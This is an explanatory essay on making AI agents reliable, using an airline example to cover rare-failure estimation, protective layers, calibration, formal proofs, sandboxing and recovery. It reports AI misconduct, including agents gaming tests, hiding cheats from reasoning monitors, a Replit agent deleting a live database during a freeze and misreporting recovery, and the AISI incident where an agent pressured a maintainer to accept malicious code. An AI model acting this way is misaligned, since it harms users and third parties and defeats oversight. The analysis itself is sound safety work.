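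The technique needs access to the model's internals, so an airline that rents its model would have to rely on the AI company to apply it. It also depends on an AI judge that can make mistakes, and Angell and colleagues tried it only on single replies from small models that do not reason before answering. For still rarer events, the estimate starts to depend on the choice of method. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared methods on very small models, for events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Methods that search for inputs that trigger the event often found none and returned an estimate of zero. Another method tended to overestimate, which made it the better choice when an underestimate would be much worse than a false alarm.

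These methods can reveal dangers that ordinary tests would miss. They are less suited to proving that a danger is absent, because the proof would depend on the shape of the tail beyond the last data point. System-side engineers propose a different way to show that.

### Splitting the target

Engineers can divide a reliability target between several components instead of demonstrating that one almost never fails. British nuclear guidance, cited by Littlewood and Strigini, does not allow claims that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needs greater reliability has to add separate safety mechanisms. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) apply the same reasoning to machine learning in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. They start from a target for a whole robot vehicle and use fault trees,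 which show which combinations of failures cause an accident, to work out how reliable the learned component must be.

At the airline, harm requires the model to fail and a protective layer to miss the failure:

P(harm) = P(model fails) × P(layer misses it, given that the model failed)

If the model fails once in 10,000 requests and the layer misses one failure in 1,000, the product is one in 10 million. By the rule of three, the first claim takes 30,000 trials without a failure and the second takes 3,000. The airline therefore needs 33,000 trials instead of 30 million, about 900 times fewer. (Each claim has its own 5% chance of error, so 95% confidence in both together takes about 37,000 and 3,700 trials.) This reduction is the main quantitative argument for protective layers, which can make a system's safety practical to show by testing as well as making the system safer.

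The saving depends on measuring the second probability on mistakes the model really makes. Testing the layer on 3,000 mistakes invented by testers could overstate how well it works. Suppose the layer is a second language model that reads each proposed cancellation and decides whether the passenger asked for it. It might catch at least 2,999 of the invented mistakes, because most of them are obvious. The first model's real mistakes come from messages that are hard to interpret, and the second model may misread the same messages. If it misses half of these mistakes, a flight is wrongly cancelled once in 20,000 requests, which is 500 times the target rate.

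The airline could test the layer on genuine failures instead, but it would have to wait for the model to produce them. At one failure in 10,000 requests, the saving disappears:

| Claim about the layer | Genuine failures it must catch without a miss | Runs of the model needed to produce them | Resulting claim about the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses fewer than 1 in 10 | 30 | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
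| Misses fewer than 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 million | 1 in 10 million |

The last row is again 30 million, the number needed to test the whole system directly. A better model makes the layer harder to test because it produces fewer failures to test the layer on. Engineers can collect failures faster from an older version of the model or from one they have altered to misbehave, as Angell and colleagues do. The engineers then need a reason to believe that those failures resemble the current model's.

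Butler and Finelli made the same argument about redundant programs. They considered three versions of a program that vote on each output, each failing once in a million executions. With one execution per second, and if the versions fail independently, the chance that at least two fail together within an hour is about 1 in 100 million. Without independence, the chance could be anything from zero to about 1%. Tests of feasible length cannot show whether the versions fail independently. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would most likely show no joint failure. An engineer who took this as proof of independence would underestimate the risk several hundredfold. Experiments are needed to find out how often separately built programs and models fail together, but no experiment of practical length can show that they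 do so only once in a billion hours.

So the case for independence has to come mainly from the design. Littlewood and Strigini recommend putting safety functions into simple subsystems, as separate as possible from the rest of the system. The airline could replace the second language model with a short program that compares the booking on each cancellation with the one the passenger logged in to, and blocks the cancellation if they differ. A clerk would handle tour organisers with many bookings. The program never reads the passenger's message, so whatever misled the model can't affect the comparison. Testers can therefore use invented cancellations, and 3,000 of them would provide some evidence of how the program will handle genuine ones.

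Even here, the failures of the model and the program may not be fully independent. If a fault in the booking database puts everyone on the flight under one booking, the model may cancel all the tickets and the program will allow it, because both rely on the same record. The 30,000 trials of the model and the 3,000 of the program would not reveal this if they all used a correct database. Engineers have to look for such problems by tracing what the two components share.

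## How can a model be made to behave more predictably?

The short program that checks cancellations covers only one kind of mistake. For everything else the agent does, such as explaining the bereavement rules or judging a scanned certificate, the airline still depends on the model. Engineers have tried to make models more predictable by removing random variation, training them in several ways, and looking for mathematical proofs of what they will do.

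### Removing numerical variation

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random using those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so the same message should always get the same answer, but in practice the answers often differ.

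Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test in which engineers asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, but then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Each token depends on the earlier ones, so the responses then diverged further.

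The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 was lost in rounding. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. The order varies because the server handles requests from many users in one batch and divides up the sums differently depending on the size of the batch. Thinking Machines found that parallel processor cores finishing in a random order, which many engineers had blamed, play no part when a model writes an answer. Given exactly the same set of requests again, the server would produce the same answers, but the airline sees only its own request, and the other users' traffic changes all the time. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference in rounding can change which one the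 model picks.

The number and type of processors also affect a model's output, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). The effect is largest in models that write out their reasoning before they answer, because a small early difference can change the rest of the reasoning and the answer.

Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that the additions happen in the same order whatever the size of the batch. All 1,000 answers were then identical. On a smaller model, the change slowed a job from 26 seconds to 42.

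Deterministic output would let the airline's engineers replay the conversation in which the agent refunded $600, see the same mistake again, and test each message only once. But they would know no more than before about messages they had not tested. In an extreme case, the functions that websites use to scramble passwords are perfectly deterministic, yet nobody can tell what they will return without running them. Language models are less erratic, but Kelly and colleagues found that they often fail on one version of a question and not on three others that are nearly identical.

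Making an agent deterministic can also disable a safeguard. A majority vote over several runs removes most random mistakes, but a deterministic agent answers the same request the same way every time, so the vote changes nothing unless the engineer rewords the request for each run.

### Training a model to report its confidence

An agent that cannot avoid a mistake may still be able to warn of it. Standard tests discourage this, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a guess costs nothing under this marking, so models learn to guess. They propose a penalty for wrong answers, which the instructions would state openly. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, handing the case over earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability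 *p* of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*, so the agent does best by answering when its confidence is above *t* and handing over otherwise. The airline can choose *t* from its costs. If a clerk's review costs $6 and a wrongful refund costs $600, the agent should decide alone only when the chance of a mistake is below 1%. That makes *t* 0.99 and the penalty 99 points.

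Trainers can also ask for a number. The model states a confidence *q* with each answer and loses (1 − q)² points if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong. This is the Brier score, which Rabanser and colleagues used to grade agents. The expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The penalty's (q − p)² term disappears when the model's stated confidence, *q*, equals its real chance of being right, *p*, so the model loses least by reporting that chance accurately. Under this penalty alone, a model could give an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence and lose nothing. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) fixes this by adding a point for each correct answer. With accurate confidence, the expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with accuracy. In the paper's experiments, models trained this way became better calibrated and were no less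 accurate, while ordinary training, which rewarded only correct answers, made calibration worse.

Training of this kind can bring out only what the model can detect, and on the Princeton group's airline tasks, most models' confidence was no better than chance at picking out mistakes. An agent that has learned to treat distress as a valid reason for a refund has no cause to doubt its decision, so its confidence will be high when it wrongly grants one. The airline also has to watch how many cases the agent hands over, because an agent that sent everything to the clerks would be useless even though it made no wrong decisions.

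### Training for forecastable failure

Stated confidence applies to one request at a time, but whoever approves the agent for release also needs to know how bad the worst of the next hundred thousand requests will be. Jones and colleagues forecast this by extending a line through the highest risk scores in a test. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on toxic messages from real users, scoring each message by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. They found the forecasts too low for all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

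A better forecasting method won't always help, because the scores of ordinary messages may hold no information about rare ones, such as those from tour groups. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore keep the same method and train the model until its behaviour matches the forecasts.

They start with a large collection of requests and split it at random into two parts. The small *fit set* stands for the tests before release, and the much larger *deployment set* stands for the requests that arrive afterwards. They use the ten highest risk scores in the fit set to forecast the highest scores in the deployment set. The error of the forecast becomes the quantity that training tries to reduce:

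L = Σ wⱼ (forecastⱼ − actualⱼ)²

Here *j* runs over the deployment scores beyond the range of the fit set, and the weights wⱼ make every tenfold increase in the number of requests count equally. After each adjustment to the model, the researchers split the collection again so that the model cannot adapt to one split. Ordinary safety training does not necessarily narrow the gap between the line and the worst case, because if it lowers all the scores by the same amount, both move down together.

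Training could also close the gap in the wrong direction, by making ordinary messages riskier until the forecast line matches the true worst case. In a trial without safeguards, which also used one fixed split, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. To prevent this, Schwarzer and Niekum let a request influence training only when that would lower its own risk score. All requests share the same model, so an adjustment that makes one safer can still make another riskier. They therefore measured the risk separately in every experiment.

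In their main experiment with a language model, the model was told never to reveal a secret password, and users tried to extract it. About 0.3% of the messages were attacks that the researchers had optimised against this model. A fit set of 44 messages usually contained none of these attacks, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. On passwords not used in training, the squared error of the forecasts fell by a factor of about 60. Training the model simply to leak less, or correcting the forecasts afterwards, cut the error by less than a factor of 6. The score was based only on the first token of the reply, so the model might have learned to leak the password later in the reply. In a follow-up with a larger model, the original leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 sampled replies and the trained version in none.

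In the second experiment, a simulated agent had to cross a grid without stepping into traps, and the squared error fell by a factor of 14. The typical error therefore shrank about fourfold, compared with about eightfold in the first experiment. On the grid, however, ordinary training to do the task better reduced the squared error by a factor of 15. That result fits the view that better models become more predictable anyway, but the password experiment does not.

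Real messages were harder. The first training runs on the toxic ones ruined the model's replies, because a constraint meant to preserve its normal behaviour acted at the wrong point. A gentler method cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of messages. The trained models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the new requests were always of the kinds used in training. The airline would therefore have to anticipate tour groups and include their messages in its training collection for the forecasts to account for them.

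### Training against written rules

Developers also write down how a model should behave and train it to comply. An airline's rules might forbid its agent to claim it has checked a document it never opened. The model attempts many tasks, a grader (often another model) compares its behaviour with the rules, and training makes the behaviour that got good grades more likely. The model learns whatever earns good grades, which can differ from what the developers intended. If an automatic check decides the grade, a model can learn to fool the check, which researchers call reward hacking or cheating. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives examples such as searching online for existing solutions and writing the expected answers directly into a program. The institute uses the word "cheating" without implying that the model means to deceive.

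Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, compares how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test of 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) ("OpenAI and Anthropic agents cheat far less than competitors") gives further results.

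| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The worst model cheated almost 80 times as often as the best, and the rates of Google's three models in the table differ by a factor of eight, so high rates are not inevitable in language models. An airline that rents its model could probably reduce this kind of misconduct more by choosing a different model than by rewriting its instructions. The tracker doesn't show how much of the difference is due to training against rules, because the models differ in many other ways. The rates are also averages over 25 scenarios. A model with a rate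 of 0.8% might cheat in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the others, and an airline whose work resembled that scenario would find it very unreliable.

A low failure rate may not hold in a different setting either. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Most copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. On a new problem with no teammates' submissions to look at, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. If the airline's agent looked up how other agents had handled similar requests, one improper refund in the records might be enough to change its behaviour.

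Penalising a model in training for cheating can change what it writes without changing what it does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of cheats that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of cheats also rose by 26%, the number it failed to mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model continued to mention its cheats about as often as before.

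This was a single small run, but the comparison makes it likely that the penalty caused the silence. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the result as a reason Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The airline could make the same mistake. If its engineers trained the agent never to write "the passenger is upset, so I will make an exception", the agent might stop writing the sentence but keep making the exceptions, and a clerk who read its notes would no longer be warned.

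### Formal guarantees

All these methods leave exceptions that only testing can find. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes proving safety instead, using three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in every situation the world model allows, or that the probability of a violation stays below a stated limit.

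At the airline, the world model would describe the bookings, the fares and what each tool does to the database. The specification might state that the agent can change only the booking the passenger logged in to. A proof is realistic here because the database follows exact rules. Engineers would probably prove that a program between the language model and the database blocks every forbidden change, rather than prove something about the language model itself, whose billions of parameters are much harder to analyse. The guarantee then holds whatever the language model does, so this form of the proposal is at least as much a way to tolerate the model's failures as a way to make its behaviour predictable.

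A proof about the world model applies to the real world only as far as the two agree, so it would not protect passengers from a fault missing from the model, such as a database error that puts a whole flight under one booking. Other harms are difficult to describe mathematically. No existing world model could be used to determine whether advice will mislead a grieving passenger, or whether a death certificate is genuine. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to include estimates of their own uncertainty, and they expect AI to help people build the models.

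Proofs have become easier to produce since 2024. ARIA, a British government research agency, put £59 million into a programme on these ideas under Dalrymple's direction. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could write programs together with proofs that they met a formal specification. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a programming language designed for such proofs, and 27% in Lean, a more general proof language. AI systems have become much better at computer-checked proofs since then.

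The main criticism concerns the world model, and this progress doesn't answer it. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that a proof is about symbols, and that nobody has models or measurements of the physical world detailed enough to turn it into a strong guarantee about the harms people fear most. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless, for example, would require predicting its effects on a human body. A limit on the probability of harm would have the same problem, because it would be only as accurate as the model used to calculate it. If Dickson is right, proofs will be most useful where the rules are already exact, as in the booking database. An airline can also write a simple check there without a proof, although a proof would show that the check has no gaps.

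## How can a system survive a model's failure?

Better training and formal proofs can make an agent's failures rarer, but some will still happen. Suppose the airline has a second agent that makes 10,000 changes a day to its booking database, correcting misspelt names, merging duplicate records and moving passengers when the timetable changes. Occasionally, one of these changes is destructive. For example, the agent might merge the records of two passengers called Maria Silva and delete one woman's ticket. Protective layers can block such a change, limit how far the damage spreads, or undo the change afterwards.

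### Permissions and isolation

The first protection is to limit what the agent can do. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, recommended giving every program only the access its job requires, a rule known as least privilege. The refund agent needs one passenger's booking, so the airline's server can issue it a key that opens only that booking and expires when the conversation ends. With only this key, the agent can't cancel other passengers' tickets, however badly it misreads a message. Written procedures alone don't restrict the agent in this way. Pan and colleagues say that engineers must translate them into permissions and checks that the agent can't waive.

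*Toward an Agentic Infused Software Ecosystem* (Marron, 2026) outlines a programming language with such limits built in. In one example, a model reads the message "lunch was $45.50" and works out half the bill, and a conventional program then pays a friend. The model has no access to the payment password. The payment function accepts an amount only if it is below a set limit or if someone has approved that exact sum for that exact person. With a $100 limit, the payment would still go through if the model returned $45.50 instead of $22.75, but an unapproved payment of $100 or more would be blocked.

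Permissions also can't remove a power that the job requires. The database agent has to merge records, so it can merge the wrong ones. Engineers can first let it work on a copy of the database in a *sandbox*, an environment closed off from the real bookings, so that nobody loses a ticket if it makes a wrong merge.

However, sandboxes can have flaws that let a model out. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (2026) describes how the company moved the training and testing of its models into offline environments with several layers of isolation. It then had its strongest models attack the barriers, and they found ways out of hardened virtual machines (simulated computers that run inside real ones) and new paths to the internet. The airline's agent isn't assigned to attack its sandbox, but the result is still a reason not to rely on a single barrier. The agent also has to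 work outside the sandbox eventually, because the airline wants its real database corrected.

### Staged actions and limits

Once the agent works on real bookings, the airline can make its actions easy to undo. When the agent deletes a record, the database can hide it and keep it for 30 days. A timetable change can apply to ten passengers first and to the other 170 an hour later, if nobody has complained. Irreversible steps, such as emailing the passengers, should come last.

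Limits on speed restrict the damage while a mistake is still unnoticed. If the agent can cancel at most 20 tickets an hour and staff take two hours to notice that something is wrong, it can wrongly cancel at most 40. In general,

maximum damage = permitted rate × time until someone stops it

The airline can reduce either factor. If it sets a low rate limit, though, a clerk will have to raise it on the day of a snowstorm, when the agent may have hundreds of legitimate changes to make.

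Spending also needs a limit. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, describe a system that kept retrying after it received a garbled reply from one of its tools, running up $2,400 in charges over a weekend. A cap of $100 a day would have kept the loss to a few hundred dollars. They also tested *circuit breakers*, which cut off a component after repeated errors (in their tests, five within 30 seconds). The rest of the system then gets a prepared reply instead of waiting. Conventional circuit breakers count error messages, but a model's wrong answer is usually marked as a success, so Paul and Nandy's version also has to monitor answer quality.

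### Checks and a simple fallback

A check is more useful if the system has something else to try when an answer fails. Brian Randell's *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (1975) describes one way to arrange this, called a *recovery block*. The computer saves its state, runs the preferred program and applies an acceptance test to the result. If the result fails, the computer restores the saved state and tries a second program, usually a simpler one. If every alternative fails, the block reports an error to whatever called it.

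At the airline, the preferred program would be the agent, which proposes new flights for a passenger after a timetable change. The test might require a seat on every leg and at least an hour for each connection. If the proposal fails the test, a conventional program picks the next flight with a free seat, and if there isn't one, a clerk takes over. The system catches only the faults its test checks for, so this one would accept a proposal with an unnecessary night in Frankfurt.

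Recovery blocks test a finished result. A moving machine may have to switch to its backup sooner, because by the time the result is visibly wrong, the backup may no longer be able to save the machine. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Lui Sha, 2001) describes a design for this problem called the *Simplex architecture*. A complex controller normally runs the machine, a simple and thoroughly verified one stands by, and a monitor selects which one to use. Sha's best-known example is the Boeing 777, which backed up its new, sophisticated flight controller with a secondary one based on the well-understood control laws of the older 747.

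The monitor has to switch while the simple controller can still recover. Engineers therefore calculate the recoverable states in advance. They describe the machine's state by a list of numbers *x*, such as its speed and angle, and look for a quantity

V(x) = xᵀPx

where P is a table of constants. They choose P so that V keeps falling whenever the simple controller is in charge, and so that every state with V ≤ 1 lies within the safety limits. If the simple controller takes over when V is below 1, V stays below 1 and the machine stays safe. The complex controller can therefore do anything at all, including something foolish, as long as the monitor intervenes before V reaches 1. The engineers don't need to know how the complex controller works, which makes the idea attractive for language models.

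An airline can sometimes find an equivalent of V, even though it has no equation of motion. Suppose a storm grounds a flight and the agent has to rebook 180 passengers, taking account of families, connections and hotel costs. The fallback is to put each waiting passenger on the next flight with a free seat. This works only while flights over the next two days have at least as many free seats as there are passengers still waiting, so the monitor checks that condition before each change the agent makes. If a change would violate the condition, the monitor blocks it and the fallback takes over. There is no such count for advice to a bereaved passenger, and the fallback there is a clerk or the published fare rules.

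### Restarting and restoring

Some errors take less work to clear than to diagnose. Joe Armstrong, who co-created the programming language Erlang at the telecoms company Ericsson, described a way to clear them in his thesis *Making Reliable Distributed Systems in the Presence of Software Errors* (2003). An Erlang program consists of many small processes that share no memory. A process that hits an error should crash at once instead of trying to repair itself, and a separate process, its *supervisor*, restarts it in a clean state. If the process keeps crashing, the supervisor stops restarting it and passes the problem to a supervisor above it.

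Restarting an agent helps when its working notes contain an error, such as the entry that listed a booking as refundable, because the new copy starts with empty notes. It doesn't help with a systematic error, which the new copy will probably repeat. An agent that has gone wrong also seldom crashes. The airline can restart the agent after every failed check, but a mistake that passes the checks won't trigger a restart.

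Patterson, Brown and colleagues (2002) made the general case for fast repair in *Recovery-Oriented Computing*, a joint project of Berkeley and Stanford. They regarded failures as facts to cope with rather than problems that engineers would one day solve. The share of time that a system is available is

availability = time between failures / (time between failures + time to repair)

A system that runs for 1,000 hours between failures and takes 10 hours to repair is available 99.0% of the time. Making failures a tenth as frequent or repairs ten times as fast would raise this to 99.9%. Repair time is much easier to measure than failure frequency, since the airline can delete a test database and time its recovery in an afternoon.

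Restoring a database is harder than restarting a program, because the good changes made since the mistake are worth keeping. If the airline discovers a wrong merge after three days, the agent will have made about 30,000 other changes. The Berkeley group proposed to *rewind* the system to a point before the mistake, *repair* the cause and *replay* the later work. To do this, the airline would need to log every change and deal with those that depended on the wrong merge, such as the sale of Maria Silva's seat to somebody else.

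### What a restore window is worth

Suppose one in 100,000 of the database agent's changes is destructive. At 10,000 changes a day, the agent makes 36.5 destructive changes a year. The airline could pay for a model that makes a tenth as many, or about 3.7. Or it could keep the model and introduce a restore window, a period in which staff can undo any change. If they notice and undo 95% of the destructive changes in time, 1.8 a year become permanent. With both measures, 0.18 a year become permanent, or about one every five and a half years.

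On these numbers, the restore window does better than the tenfold improvement in the model, and it is easier to test. By the rule of three, showing that the new model makes fewer than one destructive change in a million would take 3 million changes with no destructive ones, or 300 days of the agent's work. With the window, staff still have to make about 35 repairs a year, most of which a better model would prevent.

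The calculation assumes that every destructive change is noticeable. Now suppose half are silent, meaning that nobody notices them before the window closes. Maria Silva may not look at her booking until she reaches the airport in August. If *v* is the share of destructive changes that are noticeable, the number that become permanent each year is

36.5 × (1 − 0.95v)

or a tenth of that with the better model.

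| Measures | Permanent losses a year, none silent | Permanent losses a year, half silent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5 | 36.5 |
| Model ten times better | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Restore window | 1.8 | 19.2 |
| Both | 0.18 | 1.9 |

If half the errors are silent, the restore window alone lets through five times as many losses as the better model does. The two measures work equally well when about 5% of the errors are silent. If the share is higher, the model-side engineer has the better plan, unless her colleague can improve detection.

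An airline can often catch silent errors in time. A short program could compare payments with tickets every night and list each passenger who has paid but has no ticket. If it caught 90% of the silent errors in time, permanent losses would fall from 19.2 to 2.7 a year, fewer than with the better model. An airline that doesn't know what share of its errors is silent can't tell whether to buy the program or the better model first. The better model's advantage is also uncertain, because training may remove the obvious mistakes and leave the subtle ones, which would raise the share of errors that are silent.

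### Failures that nobody notices

AI may usually fail silently. Shelby (2026) argues in *The AI Resilience Gap* that a model typically degrades instead of stopping. British financial regulators require firms to decide how much disruption to each important service they can tolerate, and firms tend to express this as a length of time, such as four hours without payments. But if a firm starts to attract a different kind of customer, its lending model's decisions can get steadily worse while the model still scores every application within seconds, so the firm would measure no disruption.

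Shelby therefore wants firms to set a tolerance for wrong answers as well as for outages. The airline could test its refund agent every morning on 200 old requests with known answers, and switch to clerks if the agent got more than ten wrong. This would reveal a general decline, for instance after the AI company changed the model without notice, but almost never a mistake that occurs once in 100,000 requests. Rare destructive changes need checks on the database itself.

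Falling back on clerks also requires that enough of them are still employed. Shelby writes that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". If an airline switched to an agent and dismissed most of its clerks, it would have no real fallback, even if its emergency plan still named them as the backup. Shelby recommends regular rehearsals, which would expose the shortage. The paper supports its case with reasoning and invented examples rather than measurements.

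Paul and Nandy collected 150 incidents in systems that combine several AI components, and classified 51% as silent. These took 4.2 days to detect on average, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. At one company, a routine job changed the method for indexing documents but not the matching method for reading search queries. The search component kept returning documents, most of them irrelevant, and the model wrote fluent answers from them for nine days until a user complained.

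Of the 150 incidents, 97 came from the public issue trackers and incident reports of 12 open-source projects, and 53 from a small number of companies. Each had to involve at least two AI components, have a documented cause, and have affected users or set off an alarm. The collection therefore can't show how often such systems fail, or whether failures between components are more common than failures of a single model. It also leaves out silent failures that nobody noticed, so the true share of silent failures and the true delay before detection are probably higher. At least one incident can't have happened as described. Paul and Nandy blame it on a threshold that changed from 0.85 to 0.85000000000000001 in transit between two programs, but standard 64-bit arithmetic stores both as the same number.

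Even so, the average delay gives a rough idea of how long a restore window should be. If detection times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 4.2 days, a one-day window would close before staff noticed 79% of the silent errors. That share would fall to 19% with a seven-day window and to less than 0.1% with a 30-day window. These figures exclude errors that nobody ever notices.

Paul and Nandy also built a test system with six components and deliberately introduced 23 faults, one for each type of failure in their collection. They ran each fault 100 times with and without each protective measure:

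| Measure | Effect in the test |
|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | A failure reached 0.4 components on average instead of 3.8 |
| Separate resources for each component | A failure affected 28% of simultaneous requests instead of 78% |
| Quality checks between components | Caught 73% of silent failures |
| Checks on the meaning of outputs | Caught 81% of errors that had passed format checks |
| Strict data formats | Prevented 92% of failures in passing data between components |

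Paul and Nandy's main result is that systems with at least three of these measures recovered 71% faster than a system with only unstructured monitoring, in 8.4 minutes instead of 28.7. They themselves call that system a naive baseline. Most production systems at least retry a failed request after a pause, and the test doesn't show how much the measures would add to that. Paul and Nandy also took the faults from the list that the measures were meant to address, and ran them all on one test system.

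Detecting a silent failure took 4.2 days in the field, about 200 times as long as the entire recovery in the unprotected test system. The test therefore shows that these measures can contain a fault that is detected within minutes. It provides much less evidence about the slow failures that made up half the collection, apart from the 73% that the quality checks caught.

### Replit's deleted database

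In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI agent from the company Replit. He had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without permission. By his account in posts on X, the agent ran a command that emptied the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and the restore worked.

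The freeze existed only as text in the conversation. The agent still held a key that let it delete the live data, so nothing enforced the instruction. Development was not isolated either, because the agent worked on the same database that the live version used. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said such a deletion should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones and announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

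Recovery was the layer that worked, although Lemkin almost didn't use it because the agent had wrongly told him it was impossible. After a failure, staff need a list of backups from the database itself, since the model that made the mistake may also be wrong about how to repair it. Detection was easy in this case because an empty database is conspicuous and the agent reported what it had done, but a few hundred altered records might have gone unnoticed until the backups expired.

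### The AI Security Institute's test

The AI Security Institute had a more serious incident in July 2026, while testing how well seven models could find protected data in a simulated computer network. According to its *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 runs acted against real people and organisations on the internet, 19 times in total. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of harm.

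The agents were trying to complete a hard task, and nobody had told them to deceive anyone. In some runs, a faulty prompt made it seem that the intended route couldn't succeed. The institute had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms both conditions and reports that Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of 43 runs.

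The main gap was in permissions. Downloading tools requires access to only a few known sites, but the agents could open accounts and send messages anywhere. They ran inside virtual machines, and none broke out or attacked the institute's own systems. This isolation protected the institute but not anyone outside it. The programmer Simon Willison was most surprised by the lack of any network sandboxing. Pan and colleagues cite the incident among cases in which an agent discovers a way out of its environment, but these agents didn't need to find one, because their network connection was open from the start.

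The institute was also slow to detect the unsanctioned actions. They began on 25 July, but it noticed them only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. Monitoring designed for the test could have raised the alarm or blocked the actions as they happened. Instead, the last safeguard was a stranger's judgement, and the institute concedes that in several cases the margin was narrow.

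The agents had no explicit instruction to leave outsiders alone, but adding one might not have reliably stopped the attack. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulation. Just before the model submitted the code, the researchers edited the summary it used to keep track of its work, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Even with all 16, the model continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section that explicitly prohibited the attack, it still continued in 3 samples out of 25. Instructions normally reach a model through its prompt, not through such a summary, so the rate might differ in practice. But a rule that fails in about one run in eight needs a second barrier, such as a firewall that blocks the connection however the model interprets its instructions.

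When asked directly, Mythos 5 often answered that the attack would harm a real person, then carried it out when the task resumed. Five of the other six models in the comparison behaved similarly, though less consistently. This is a problem for model-side engineers who rely on a model's answers about its own conduct. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 also often justified the attack with poor arguments that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that a monitor that reads the reasoning may accept these arguments. A monitor that checks only the connections an agent opens would not be exposed to them.

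The choice of model mattered too. Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, while the newer Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect this is partly because Opus 5.5 more often recognised that it might be being tested, so its record may not carry over to real work.

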